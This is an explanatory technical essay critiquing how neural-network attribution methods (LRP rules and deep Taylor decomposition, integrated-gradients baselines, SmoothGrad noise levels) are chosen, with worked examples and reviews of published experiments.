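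However, a limit on the size of the scores reveals little about their pattern, and experiments in the same paper suggest that size accounts for most of the effect. Binder and colleagues averaged maps over noisy copies of 1,000 photographs and measured how much two such averages differed. On ResNet-50 with 25 copies, the gradient averages differed 447 times as much as the α1β0 averages and 69 times as much as the α2β1 averages. After the team rescaled the maps to the same overall size, the ratios fell to 2.2 and 1.0. People normally rescale heatmaps before displaying them, so the limit can't explain much of the similarity they see.

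## The theory offered for the propagation rules

A theory that implied one propagation rule would remove the need to choose between rules by looking at heatmaps. The best-known attempt is deep Taylor decomposition, which the 2017 tutorial cited in favour of α1β0. But this theory also includes a free choice, and different choices can justify almost any division of the score.

### Expanding around a root point

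A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function f near a point x̃ using its derivatives there:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ), summed over the pixels p

Suppose f is the score for "building" and x̃ is a root point, meaning an image for which that score is 0. The first term is then 0, and the sum divides the score for the photograph x among its pixels. Each pixel receives its derivative multiplied by the difference between its values in x and x̃.

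*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a photograph of a building, whose root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. The trees and sky are the same in both versions, so they receive no relevance. The paper calls the choice of root point the "one free variable" of the approach. It recommends a root close to the photograph, but finding the nearest one takes a slow search that can fail. The paper therefore introduces variants meant to reduce the computation and "to produce better heatmaps".

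Deep Taylor decomposition, one of these variants, expands each neuron's score in terms of the neurons just below it, then repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. Each expansion needs its own root point.

### One neuron with many root points

Take the neuron from the previous section, with contributions of +3, +1 and −3. Let its three inputs all be 1 and its weights 3, 1 and −3, so that its output is 1. Its root points are all the inputs for which 3x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ = 0, which form a plane. Each point on the plane gives a division of the score:

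| Root point | Scores of the three inputs | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3, 1, −3 | Basic |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.67) | 1.5, 0.5, −1 | α2β1 |
| (0.75, 0.75, 1) | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | α1β0 |
| (0.84, 0.95, 1.16) | 0.47, 0.05, 0.47 | Squared weights |
| (1, 1, 1.33) | 0, 0, 1 | None in common use |

The last row gives the whole score to the one input that lowers the neuron's output. Any three scores that add up to 1 correspond to a point on the plane.

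Montavon and colleagues narrow the choice with further conditions. A root point should be a possible input, and the inputs to a hidden layer can't be negative if they come from a ReLU. This excludes α5β4, whose root point here is (−0.25, −0.25, −0.33), but allows every row of the table. They also want scores that are never negative, which excludes the basic rule and α2β1. As they acknowledge, this assumes that the model finds no evidence against the class. They also point out that a map can meet both this condition and conservation even if every pixel has the same score, or if the first pixel has the entire score.

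For this neuron, their preference for a nearby root would favour squared weights. The root that gives squared weights is 0.23 away from the actual input, compared with 0.35 for the α1β0 root. The root in the last row of the table is also slightly closer than the α1β0 root, at 0.33. For other neurons, the nearest root can contain negative inputs, and finding the nearest permissible one can be difficult. So they search only along the line from the actual input to a copy in which every input with a positive weight is set to 0. This line always contains a root, and the nearest root on it gives α1β0. The rule therefore follows from choosing a line that is convenient to search.

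Extending the result to deep networks requires another assumption, that each neuron's score equals its output multiplied by a factor that barely changes when the inputs change. If α1β0 was used to divide the scores in the layer above, the same derivation gives α1β0 again, and so on down to the first layer, where pixel values require a different rule. The theory also requires biases that are zero or negative. CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, the two large image networks in the paper, had some positive biases, so the team treated these biases as extra neurons that could receive part of the score.

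Montavon and colleagues compared deep Taylor decomposition with ordinary LRP, for which users typically picked α and ε to give heatmaps of "the desired quality". The best values differed between networks, whereas the deep Taylor maps looked similar on all of them. They concluded that their method needs no tuning. This is an advantage, however weak the argument for α1β0 is, because a researcher who commits to α1β0 in advance can't pick the most convincing of several maps.

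But the commitment didn't last. The same comparison found that LRP maps were sharper and assigned less of the score to irrelevant areas, and it proposed refining deep Taylor decomposition to gain these "desirable properties of a heatmap". A 2019 overview by several of LRP's developers recommended a mixture of the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. For new tasks, it advised users "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him".

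### How much the theory allows

*A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) examines what the theory implies when root points can be chosen freely. The argument starts from the fact that a ReLU network divides its possible inputs into linear regions, each with a constant gradient. A first-order expansion is exact if the root point lies in the same region as the input. If it lies in another region, the gradient there may be completely different, and there is no limit on the error.

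These regions can be tiny in a deep network, which leaves little room for a root point. Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer can't enlarge the permitted area, although it was supposed to make suitable roots easier to find. A root point in any layer must still lie in the linear region of the whole network above that layer.

They then consider two cases. In the first, the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly. The pixel scores are then the gradient multiplied by (x − x̃), plus the root point's own score. If the root point is a black image coded as 0, with a score of 0, this becomes the gradient multiplied by the input, which is the basic rule again. This result is awkward for deep Taylor decomposition, which was meant to improve on noisy gradients. Fixed root points are also a natural choice, since a user would need to find only one per region.

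In the second case, the root points move with the input. The scores in an upper layer then depend on its root point, and the expansion in the layer below differentiates those scores. The final map therefore depends on how the root point would move if the input changed. The theory requires only that the root stay in the permitted region, so a user can choose this movement to produce any map.

In a small example network, two pixels, x₁ and x₂, feed two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂). Both pixels have the value 2, so the output is 4.

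1. For the hidden layer, choose the root point (0.5 + a(h₁ − h₂), 0.5), where a is any number. Because h₁ = h₂ for this image, the root point is (0.5, 0.5) whatever the value of a.
2. Expanding the output gives the first hidden neuron a score of h₁ − 0.5 − a(h₁ − h₂) and the second a score of h₂ − 0.5. Both scores equal 1.5 for this image.
3. For the pixels, choose the root point (1, 1), so each pixel differs from its root value by 1.
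4. The first neuron's score has a derivative of 1 − a for pixel 1 and a for pixel 2. The second neuron's score has derivatives of 0 and 1.
5. Multiplying by the differences and adding gives pixel 1 a score of 1 − a and pixel 2 a score of 1 + a.

| a | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 4 |

The network treats the two pixels identically, so only the first row is sensible. But every row uses the same network, image and root points for that image. The scores in every row also add up to 2, the difference between the network's outputs for the image and for the pixel root point, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the problem.

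Montavon and colleagues recommend root points where the output is 0, but the root points in this example do not meet that condition. With only positive weights, meeting it would leave (0, 0) as the only choice for the hidden root point. But with some negative weights, a neuron has many root points where the output is 0, as the first table shows, and they divide its score differently.

Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify anything is insufficient. They contrast it with Shapley values, the only scores that satisfy a particular set of four conditions. Their conclusion about the justification for α1β0 seems right, but the rule could still give accurate maps even if its justification is poor.

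### Where the root points fall in practice

Users of the rules never compute root points, because the score formulas don't require them. Sixt and Landgraf computed them to check whether the points lie in the right region. Their network had ten inputs and three layers of ten neurons each, with random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradient at each input with the gradient at the root points.

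If the rules followed the theory, the gradients would match every time. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, they matched for 38.70% of root points, and none of the rules tested reached 100%. The share of root points that are actually in the right region may be lower, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output at the gamma rule's root point was the same as at the original input, so the root point can't explain the output.

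The percentages come from one tiny, untrained network, so they are weak evidence about VGG-16 or any other network in use. They still show that the rules do not guarantee valid root points. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they can have far more regions. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

### A test with known relevant objects

The best defence of α1β0 comes from a benchmark. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the program that generates the questions records which object each one concerns. The grey surface, unlike the background of an ordinary photograph, gives the network almost nothing to rely on except the objects'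 shadows.

On 39,761 simple questions, Arras and colleagues measured what fraction of each map's score fell on the object the question was about, counting only questions the network answered correctly. LRP did best, averaging 0.85, compared with 0.71 for integrated gradients and 0.49 for the plain gradient. The best-performing version of LRP came from deep Taylor decomposition and used α1β0 in every hidden layer, with a special rule for the pixels. Adding the epsilon rule in the last three layers gave similar or slightly worse results, and using it everywhere gave very poor ones. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found a clear advantage for mixed rules on photographs, so the best rule seems to depend on the network and the task.

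The team chose every method's settings on the same questions it used to report the scores. It also tried ten ways of combining the three colour values and kept the best for each method. With so many questions, luck probably explains little of LRP's lead, and the same settings scored 0.82 on a set of more complex questions. Both sets used the same images and network, though, so the results don't show that these settings would be best elsewhere.

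Sixt and colleagues found that α1β0 maps converge to the same pattern for every class. Arras and colleagues could not confirm that this harmed the maps of their 12-layer network, and they suggested that it might matter mainly in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf tested this by training a network of the same design, which reached 93.47% accuracy, close to the original's 93.3%. They compared each of 1,000 α1β0 maps for the correct answer with two others, one for a wrong answer of the same type (such as "cube" instead of "sphere") and one for a different question about the same scene. In their examples, changing the question moved the highlights to other objects, but changing the answer made no visible difference to the map.

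The network's design explains the difference. It combines the question with the image features from every pair of positions before its later layers process them. The question therefore affects the activity of the neurons that α1β0 uses to divide the score. The choice of answer affects only where the backward pass starts, and convergence removes most of that information as the pass moves toward the input.

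So both teams' results can be correct. The benchmark tests whether a map finds the object the question is about, and α1β0 does this well. The benchmark doesn't test whether the map explains why the network answered "sphere" rather than "cube", which α1β0 apparently can't show.

Arras and colleagues argue that we should expect similar maps for different classes, because an image classifier processes a picture in much the same way for every class until its final layer. This is a fair point about which object should be bright, since evidence for "sphere" and "cube" would come from the same place. But a feature can count for "sphere" and against "cube", and a rule that discards negative contributions can't show that difference.

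### Later rules for transformers

Later work on LRP still treats the freedom to design rules as an advantage. *AttnLRP* (2024), which extends LRP to transformers, the networks behind most language models, argues that custom rules let the method handle new kinds of layer and give more faithful explanations. Attention layers multiply attention weights by values, so LRP needs a rule for dividing the product's score between them. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), an earlier method passed the score only through the values. *AttnLRP* used deep Taylor decomposition to derive a rule that includes the attention weights, and it did better on tests that insert or delete parts of the input.

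The test results are a reason to prefer the new rule over the earlier one. The derivation adds little support, because other root points would have given other rules. The derivation also doesn't prevent basic faults. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* proves that the new rule can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

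## The baseline in integrated gradients

Integrated gradients explains an output by comparing the input with a baseline, an input that stands for absent features. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. The method needs only one baseline for the whole network, which the user can look at, whereas deep Taylor decomposition needs a root point for every neuron. But changing the baseline can reverse the ranking of the features, and the method's theory doesn't determine which baseline is right.

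### From a baseline to a set of scores

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients for outputs that level off. Their example is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map attributes none of the output of 1 to x. The method instead adds up the gradients along the path from the baseline to the input.

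Let x be the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is black, the photograph fades in from darkness. By the chain rule, the output F changes along this line at the rate

Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, summed over the features i

Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in the output, F(x) − F(x′). The score of feature i is its own term in that total:

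(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the derivative taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The scores therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, so x gets a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in F.

A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to get within 5%, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). This check can reveal that too few points were used, but not that the baseline is bad, because the equation holds for every baseline.

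Their other conditions don't help the user choose a baseline either. One is that networks computing the same function must get the same scores, and another is that a feature the network ignores must score 0. Curved paths from the baseline to the input also meet these conditions, so the team argued for the straight line by saying that it treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the claim that this makes the method unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved that each of four sets of conditions singles it out within a class of methods. All of this work is about how to divide the change in output once the user has picked a baseline.

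### One model and two opposite rankings

Suppose a model looks at two pixels, a and b, whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and computes

f = 3 − 3a + b

The input is a = 0, b = 1, for which the output is 4. The derivatives are −3 and 1 everywhere, so each score is the derivative multiplied by the pixel's difference from the baseline:

| Baseline (a, b) | Output at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
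|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Opposite of the input (1, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Integrated gradients gives all the attribution to pixel b with a black baseline and to pixel a with a white one. Both rows satisfy completeness, and neither contains any approximation error because the model is linear. Each row explains how the output differs from the output for its own baseline. Pixel a can't contribute to the difference from a black picture because it is already black. Somebody who sees only the black-baseline heatmap will probably conclude that the model ignores a, even though turning a white would lower the output by 3, while turning b black would lower it by only 1.

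Even the meaning of "a baseline of zeros" depends on how the network codes brightness. If black is −1 and white is 1, zeros mean mid-grey, and the scores become 1.5 and 0.5. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) found that when a constant is added to the inputs, whether integrated gradients still gives the same map depends on the baseline.

### How black became the usual choice

Sundararajan and colleagues set two requirements for a baseline. The network's score for the class should be near zero at the baseline, so that the feature scores add up to nearly the whole output. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. Without this second requirement, the baseline could be a picture of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed change that makes its "elephant" score zero, and traces of that picture would show up in the map.

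A black image meets both requirements for many classifiers, but the paper acknowledges that an image of random noise does too. The paper's reason for preferring black is that it may give "cleaner visualizations" of edges. So appearance influenced the choice, although the two requirements had already narrowed the options.

Black is not always neutral for the network, either. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, show that an object detector given a black image still outputs boxes and class scores. They defend black anyway, arguing that people describe a picture's content relative to black, as they describe a car's speed relative to the road. The comparison is a good argument for having some baseline, but not for black in particular, since beams of light in a dark room and ink on white paper suggest different baselines.

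They also propose judging a map by its attribution error, the gap between its scores and the quantity they are meant to explain. If that quantity is the change in output from the baseline, exact integrated gradients has no error with any baseline, so this measure gives no reason to prefer a black one.

### Six meanings of "missing"

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compared alternative baselines on Inception V4, an image classifier. With a black baseline, the map for a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. A baseline of any other constant colour has the same problem, because a pixel that matches the baseline must score 0.

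In their clearest example, a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is 0. The score for blood sugar is the average gradient times the difference between the patient's level and the baseline. With a baseline of zero, that difference is 0 − 0, so the score is 0 and the explanation of the patient's high risk leaves out a value that would be fatal. Zero is a poor baseline here because it means the patient has no blood sugar, not that the level is unknown.

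Each baseline they considered has its own meaning of "missing":

| Baseline | What a missing pixel looks like | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | One fixed colour | Pixels of that colour always score 0 |
| Maximum distance | The allowed value furthest from the real one | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the picture |
| Blur | A blend of the pixel and its neighbours | Smooth areas barely differ from the baseline, so fine detail gets more of the score |
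| Uniform noise | Any allowed value, all equally likely | A random value may happen to match the real one |
| Gaussian noise | The real value plus a random error | The same, and the user must also set the size of the error |
| Training data | The value in some other training picture | The scores take more samples to settle |

The maximum-distance baseline, shown in the last row of the two-pixel table, gives every pixel its opposite value. It has no blind spot, but it is more like a photographic negative than an absence of information.

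Averaging over many random baselines removes the accidental matches. This is the idea of expected gradients, a method from Erion and colleagues. It repeatedly draws a baseline x′ from some distribution and a random α between 0 and 1, computes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point on the path, and averages the results. The scores then add up to F(x) minus the average output over the baselines. (With Gaussian noise, the formula is very similar to SmoothGrad's.)

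The user must now choose a distribution, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem. They do give a reason for using the training data that doesn't depend on how the heatmap looks, which is that supervised learning already assumes new inputs come from the same distribution. But the result can depend heavily on that data. In the two-pixel model, if each pixel is white in a share p of the training pictures, a scores 3p and b scores 1 − p. Pixel a ranks first only if p is above 0.25, so collections of night photographs and beach photographs could give opposite rankings for the same model and input. In practice a network has one training set, so the user has less freedom than when choosing a baseline colour.

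### Digits with a patch in the corner

The maps from the training-data, Gaussian and blurred baselines all looked reasonable. Sturmfels and colleagues then built a case in which judging maps by eye fails.

They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and set the brightness of a patch in the top left corner of every image to 255 × y/9, where y is the digit shown. The patch was black for a 0, a medium grey of about 113 for a 4, and white for a 9. A network trained to read the altered images reached more than 99% accuracy. By removing the patch from the test images, they confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

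They then compared two maps. One came from applying an edge detector to the image and blurring the result, which traces the strokes of the digit. The other came from expected gradients with the training data as its baseline, and it highlighted the patch. People expect a digit classifier to look at the strokes, so the edge detector's map is more plausible, even though it contains no information about the network.

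The team calls the example contrived, and it compares expected gradients with an edge detector, not with another baseline. But the effect of a black baseline follows from the formula for integrated gradients. In an image of the digit 0, the patch is black, so it would get a score of zero however much the network depends on it. The background is black too, so the entire score would fall on the strokes of the digit. The map would look excellent but miss the cue the network was using. A white baseline would instead hide the patch in images of a 9.

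### Removal tests did not settle the choice

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to compare the baselines by measurement. They ran perturbation tests on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly, removing the highest-scoring pixels by substituting either an average value or a blurred version.

The training-data and uniform baselines did better than most of the others. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them. That advantage is suspect because blurring then represents missing pixels in both the map and the test. The team wonders whether a test that replaces pixels with uniform noise would similarly favor the uniform baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, the replacement value determines which attribution methods score best.

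Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so a network can often predict the value of a single removed pixel. A second test therefore removed a whole box of pixels around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map has its centre of mass in the middle of the image, where objects in photographs tend to be.

There were further reasons for doubt. The team used 500 samples for every baseline, although constant baselines need fewer than random ones, and described its blur and noise strengths as somewhat arbitrary. A picture with pixels removed is also unlike the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange and not because the pixels were important. The same objection applies to integrated gradients itself, which evaluates the network on half-faded pictures. The team concluded that it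 could not name a best baseline.

Later measurements confirm that the choice matters a lot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored three methods with a perturbation test on 500 ImageNet pictures, where a higher score is better:

| Method | Zeros | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
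| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Integrated gradients does clearly worse than the guided version when the baseline is zeros, but slightly better when the baseline is blurred. Zeros are the worst of the three baselines for integrated gradients and the best for the spectral version. A researcher comparing a new method with integrated gradients can therefore make the new method look much better by keeping the usual baseline of zeros.

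### Tables of numbers

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar comparison on tabular data, where nobody can judge a map by whether it falls on an object. They used five datasets, including ones on credit-card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending, and four attribution methods that need a baseline. For each combination, they replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the model's accuracy fell.

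No baseline was best in every case. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines often did well, and so did an average of training examples. The uniform and maximum-distance baselines often did little or no better than a random control. For photographs, by contrast, uniform noise had been among the best. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values may be too unlike real data in a table with very different columns, and that the maximum-distance baseline may be an outlier.

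The team rescaled every continuous feature to have an average of 0, so in the blood-sugar example a baseline of zeros stands for a person with average blood sugar rather than none. This probably helps to explain why the constant baseline did so well. The result doesn't show that a baseline of zeros works on raw measurements.

The study uses only one kind of removal test, with one replacement value. Its networks are small, with a single hidden layer, and were chosen so that the noise would have a visible effect. The results are good evidence that the best baseline depends on the data, but weaker evidence for any particular baseline.

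### Baselines on the decision boundary

Researchers have since proposed several principles for choosing a baseline. For a model with two classes, *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends the point closest to the input that lies among the training data and where the model gives each class a probability of 0.5.

The search starts from an example and moves it towards a randomly chosen example of the less probable class. The steps shrink as the probability approaches 0.5, where the search stops. Many searches give many points on the decision boundary, and the user picks the one nearest to the input. On synthetic datasets, the points generally agreed with the boundaries found by other methods. This shows that the search works, but not that the resulting maps are more faithful.

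Morasso and colleagues count it as an advantage that their baseline gives only positive scores. In a linear model, the shortest route to the boundary runs along the gradient, so each feature differs from the baseline in proportion to its weight. Multiplying that difference by the weight gives a score proportional to the square of the weight, which can't be negative. Deep Taylor decomposition with the nearest root point also divides the output in proportion to the squared weights.

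Take f = 3 − 3a + b again, put the boundary at an output of 2, and let both pixels have a brightness of 0.2, for which the output is 2.6. The nearest boundary point and a mid-grey picture are both neutral:

| Baseline (a, b) | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest point (0.38, 0.14) | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

Pixel b is darker than mid-grey, which lowers the output, so it counts as evidence against the class with the mid-grey baseline but as weak evidence in favour when the baseline is the nearest point on the boundary. The nearest point on this boundary always gives pixel a nine times the score of pixel b, whatever the input, so the map shows the model's weights but very little about the particular picture.

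The proposal replaces visual judgement with conditions that a researcher can fix in advance, but the researcher still has to choose how to measure distance. For example, recording blood sugar in different units would change which boundary point is nearest, and therefore the scores.

### Healthy versions of medical images

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, argue that the baseline for a diseased patient's image should be a healthy version of the same image. One of their datasets contains pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where disease can appear as an absence of normal pressure. A baseline of zeros matches the diseased regions, so it removes them from the map, as in the blood-sugar example.

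Nobody has a healthy image of the same patient at the same moment, so the team generates one. One of their two generators uses the classifier's feedback to push the image towards "healthy", and the other adds noise to the image and reconstructs it as a healthy one without consulting the classifier. They measured what share of each map's score falls outside the region that the dataset marks as diseased:

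| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Training data | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Healthy version, with classifier feedback | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Healthy version, without it | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The healthy versions do best overall, though blur is about as good on chest X-rays. But overlap with the marked region measures plausibility, as Geiger and colleagues say. Suppose the classifier relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generator changed only the diseased tissue, the label would be identical in the image and the baseline, so it would score 0. A medically perfect baseline could therefore hide a cue like the corner patch.

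The team also ran removal tests but decided not to rely on them. As a control, they took the map from the zeros baseline and erased everything outside the marked region. If the tests rewarded medically correct explanations, this map should have done very well, but it didn't. The team suggest that either the removals made the images unnatural or the classifier used information outside the region, but they could not tell which. If the classifier did use that information, the problem is with the overlap measure rather than the tests. Without the tests, the main criterion is agreement with doctors, which is the visual criterion in numerical form.

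Their best evidence comes from an artificial dataset. They implanted a tumour-shaped object in a random half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it. The original scans were exact healthy versions of the altered ones, and the object was the only systematic difference between the classes, so a faithful map should highlight it. The maps got steadily worse as the baseline changed from the original scan to the generated versions and then to zeros. This supports using healthy baselines when the classifier detects the disease, but it can't establish that a real classifier does so.

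### Defining "no information" by the prediction

The reference in *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, rather than a picture. The method changes the photograph in small steps until the network's prediction is close to this reference, and adds up the gradients along the way. The network's uncertainty defines "nothing", so nobody has to decide whether black or grey represents it.

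But many different pictures can give equally uncertain predictions, so the method needs further settings to determine which one it reaches. Some limit how much the prediction and the picture can change in one step, and others penalise rough textures in the picture and in the changes to it. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned these settings separately for each network, using a combination of three perturbation scores. The results were most sensitive to the limit on changes to the picture and the penalty on rough textures.

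The proposed method was compared with ten others on six networks. It had the best average on five of them for one score, which measures whether the size of the attributions matches the growth in the network's confidence as pixels return. On the two standard perturbation scores, a method that follows a path of progressively blurred pictures came first. The test also used blurring, and the paper suggests that this may have helped. The proposal replaces the visual criterion with a numerical one, but the user now has to choose several settings instead of one baseline, and the choice depends on the perturbation test. The paper describes the reference prediction as an "explicit design choice", since a user could equally pick a tie between two classes.

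*Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) modifies expected gradients by weighting baselines according to a "fitness" score. This also avoids picking a baseline by eye, but the fitness score itself has to be justified.

### Choosing the comparison first

Another response is to accept that every map depends on a comparison. Sarpong and Commey's survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) treats an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because choosing one makes the question behind the map explicit.

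Choosing the baseline to fit the question seems the most promising approach, since people can often do this before seeing a map. A doctor who wants to know why a classifier called a scan diseased rather than healthy has reason to use a healthy version of the scan as the baseline. An engineer who suspects that the classifier relies on the label in the corner needs a baseline without the label. The two maps may differ and both be correct, because they answer different questions.

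But a clear question doesn't always supply a usable baseline. In climate science, a natural question is how today's conditions differ from the average, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that the average of many variables may be a state that never occurs. The training data would then contain nothing like it, so the network's gradients near the baseline may be unreliable.

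## The noise level in SmoothGrad

Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the photograph, so the user chooses an amount of noise instead of a baseline. People chose the usual amount, 10% to 20%, by looking at heatmaps. More noise makes the maps cleaner and more similar across networks, but there is much weaker evidence that it makes them more faithful.

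### Why gradient maps look noisy

A raw gradient map usually shows scattered bright dots that cluster only roughly on the object. Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced SmoothGrad in 2017, considered several possible explanations. One is that the dots are accurate because the network relies on pixels scattered across the image. They wrote that nobody could tell in advance whether the noise reflects "an underlying truth about how networks perform classification".

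"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" favours the explanation that gradient maps look noisy because the derivatives change sharply over tiny distances. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. The paper's experiment moved in small steps from one photograph towards a copy with a little random noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). The two looked identical to a person, and the network classified every step correctly. But the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed a lot compared with the largest derivative in the map, so that pixel could be bright in one map and dark in the next.

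Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, give a more general reason. They treat the output as a sum of slow and fast waves in the pixel values. Differentiating a wave multiplies its height by its frequency, so fast ripples can dominate the gradient even if they barely affect the output. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) never differs from the straight line y = x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), ranges from −9 to 11.

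### The formula and its usual settings

Let M(x) be the gradient map for the photograph x. SmoothGrad computes

M̂(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + εₖ), summed over k = 1 to n

Each εₖ is a fresh set of random numbers, one per pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. SmoothGrad has two settings, the number of samples n and the noise level σ, which users give as a percentage of the range of pixel values. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, 10% noise means a σ of 25.5.

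The noise level σ determines which average SmoothGrad estimates, and taking more samples makes that estimate more precise. In the ripple example, a σ of 0.01 gives an average derivative of almost exactly 1, the slope of the underlying line. With a σ of 0.001, the average still ranges from about −5 to 7, however many samples the user takes.

Smilkov and colleagues chose the noise level by looking at maps of five photographs of gazelles at several levels, using 50 samples for each map. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to them to balance the sharpness of the map against keeping the structure of the photograph, though they added that the ideal level depends on the image. They also looked at maps made with increasing numbers of samples and saw little change beyond 50. They explained that they judged the maps by eye because "quantitative evaluation of a map remains an unsolved problem".

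The choice of 50 samples is easier to defend than the choice of noise level. An average that has stopped changing as samples are added is probably close to its final value, however the map looks, but the map doesn't settle in this way as the noise level increases. Keeping the structure of the photograph is also a strange requirement for a map meant to explain the network, because a map can resemble the photograph for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned, as Zheng and colleagues argued about modified gradients.

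Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad consistently more "visually coherent" than integrated gradients or the raw gradient. Inspecting a random sample guards against picking flattering examples, but they still counted any highlight on the background as a fault. For photographs with two objects, they subtracted the map for one class from the map for the other. This is a better criterion because it at least checks whether the map depends on the class, but they judged these differences by eye too.

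The 2017 advice is still followed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites it, along with its own visualisations, to justify a noise level of 5% to 20% and about 50 samples. It also acknowledges that the noise in its maps might encode "real features of the learned model", in which case the smoothing removes them.

### A smoothed gradient belongs to a smoothed model

Consider a single ReLU, f(x) = max(0, x), at x = −0.1. The gradient is 0, because a tiny change in x leaves the output at 0. On a noisy copy, the gradient is 1 if the noise exceeds 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The smoothed gradient is therefore the probability that the noise exceeds 0.1, which is Φ(−0.1/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

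| Noise σ | Smoothed gradient | Average output on noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 |

The 0.16 is arguably more useful than the 0, since it reflects that a slightly larger x would switch the neuron on. The 0.46 is harder to defend, because with noise of 1 the method hardly distinguishes a neuron that is on from one that is off. At x = +0.1, where the neuron is on and the true gradient is 1, the same noise gives 0.54.

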